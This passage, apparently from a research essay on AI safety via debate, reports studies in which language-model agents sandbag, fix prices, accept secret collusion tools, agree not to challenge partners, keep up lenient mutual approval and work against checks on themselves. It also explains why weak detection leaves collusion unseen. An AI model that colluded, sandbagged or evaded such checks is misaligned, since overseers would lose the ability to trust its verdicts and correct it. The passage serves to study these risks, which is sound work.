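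Generalisation splitting slowed recovery even in debaters that sandbagged badly, so it doesn't depend on skill at sandbagging. Its effect in stronger models is harder to predict, because they might carry lessons from one subject to another more readily or separate them more cleanly. Brown and colleagues tested only small models on question-answering tasks and didn't try realistic countermeasures, which might easily have stopped the behaviour.

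Kenton and colleagues raise a related concern about their judge, which had a similar architecture and training data to the debater. A person or a much weaker model overseeing a far stronger one might fail in different ways. They respond that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep the gap in ability modest. This is a reasonable defence of their choice of judge, but it doesn't address the debater's motives, because a new generation could have an aim that its predecessor lacked.

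### What a null result is worth

Suppose researchers read 300 independent debates and find no collusion. The true rate could still be above zero, and the usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If readers recognise a fraction s of the collusive debates they see, the bound after n debates is:

(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

| Debates read | Readers spot every case | Readers spot one in five | Readers spot one in fifty |
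|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 70% | No bound |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

If readers catch every case of collusion, finding none in 300 debates rules out a rate much above 1%. If they catch only one case in five, the upper bound rises to about 5%. If they catch only one in fifty, finding none is compatible with collusion in nearly half of all debates.

The readers' detection rate matters as much as the number of debates, but nobody has measured it. Researchers could mix in debates between models instructed to collude and count how many the readers find. If those models collude clumsily, the test would overestimate the detection rate, because a reader who catches a debater discussing its instructions to be wrong may still miss one that colludes by raising a true but minor objection.

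The bound also holds only if the debates are independent. If the 300 debates consist of ten on each of 30 questions, and outcomes on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 55 independent debates. The bound for perfect readers then rises from 1% to more than 5%.

Even a random sample of 300 debates can easily miss collusion that is confined to a rare subject. If that subject comes up in one debate in 500, the sample has only a 45% chance of including it. Researchers who want a useful bound on collusion need to sample the subjects where a model might have a reason to collude.

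Such a bound does not carry over to a more capable model, because the calculation treats the debates as draws from one model under one set of conditions. A newer model may collude at a different rate, and it may also hide collusion better, which would lower s. A correct finding of no collusion in an 8-billion-parameter model could still give no reassurance about Claude Fable 5.

### Agents that collude outside debate

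Models do collude in other settings when the incentives favour it. In one simulated auction, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Their prompts told them to maximise profit and gave them an optional messaging channel, but didn't suggest coordinating. Sellers used the channel to agree on minimum prices, and some arranged to take turns winning. Another model scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. Across 13 models, the share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

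These percentages are rough because they depend on one model's reading of the logs. The prompts also described each agent as a pure execution algorithm whose risk checks were handled by another system, which may have made the agents less cautious. The messages are harder to dismiss, since sellers openly asked one another not to undercut.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether a model would accept a tool for colluding. They offered agents in two four-player games either a private message channel or exclusive strategic hints, and told them that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

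Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer, but when a neutral description left out the unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel in 58% of offers and the hints in 90%, while Claude accepted the channel in 100% and the hints in 49%. Wording that explicitly raised ethical concerns cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16%. A refusal under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is consistently unwilling to collude.

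The models were worse at finding a willing partner. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hints, they chose Claude in 97% and 95% of cases, and Claude turned down every invitation. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers of hints led to a working alliance. This test was harder than a debate between copies of the same model, but it suggests that a model willing to collude can't necessarily tell which others are willing.

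One of the games, Liar's Bar, resembles a debate in that a player claims that face-down cards match a target, and the next player may challenge the claim. When the alliance members had the private channel, their average challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained a pact not to challenge each other.

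Zeng and Rudzicz ran these full games only with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was also the critic in Brown and colleagues' first experiment. So a model of this size can go easy on a partner if it has a private channel and something to gain. The small debaters in whom nobody saw collusion had neither, so weakness alone doesn't explain its absence.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used newer models and a task closer to criticism. Two agents checked code and then accepted or rejected each other's work. They were allowed to accept it only after reading the partner's complete log, but the log was always too large for the message channel, so the rules always required a rejection. But the agents were rewarded for verdicts that matched whether the work was correct, which usually favoured acceptance. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

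Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it under different conditions. When told that rewards had stopped, GPT-6-Luna pairs still accepted each other's work in 56% of episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in 100% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pairs in 97%. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every case. Agents that had never received the reward did not start it.

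This collusion is mild, because the agents broke a rule they couldn't satisfy and weren't trying to get bad work approved. When Cahyono let the full logs through and planted faults in one partner's work, the other agent accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with two of the models and in 2 of 45 with the third. But the persistence of the behavior is a concern for debate. A critic that learned to be lenient in one task, and kept a record of it, might stay lenient in a later task where leniency no longer helps it.

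Some evidence also suggests that models can work against a check on themselves. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training. *PROVE* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another worked together against a check.

### Why sellers' profits don't carry over

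The auction results are weak evidence of how often debaters would collude, because sellers can gain jointly by colluding and debaters in a constant-sum debate cannot. The pairs in Liar's Bar could also gain jointly, at the expense of the other two players.

Repeated play makes the difference clearer. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the standard explanation for stable high prices, in which a firm avoids a profitable price cut because it could start a price war. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 a round by keeping prices high and 5 by competing, and a seller that undercuts earns 15 once before the price war begins. Let δ be the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Keeping the pact pays if:

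δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 5) = 0.5

For debaters who swap roles, take one round to be two debates. By the earlier figures, each earns 1 with or without a pact and 1.5 by betraying it, so the condition becomes:

δ ≥ (1.5 − 1) / (1.5 − 1) = 1

A debater that values later rewards even slightly less than immediate ones would break this pact, because the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter it. A price war hurts both sellers, but when a debating pact breaks down, each side still earns the same average reward as before.

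*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) identifies another obstacle to collusion between sellers. An agent with poorer market data can't reliably detect when its rival breaks the pact, so it can't credibly threaten punishment, and collusion requires more patience. Debaters could easily detect a betrayal because the attack appears in the transcript. But they usually start each debate with no memory of earlier ones, so they couldn't retaliate later even if retaliation worked.

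A reward that isn't constant-sum could bring back some of the sellers' motive. In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one of the researchers describes a game they hope to use in training, in which debaters who agree receive nothing, or a penalty if both are wrong. If the judge misses the error, a critic that agrees escapes the penalty but gives up the reward it could have won by objecting. If the judge is likely to reject a correct objection, the critic may do better by agreeing, even without an outside motive.
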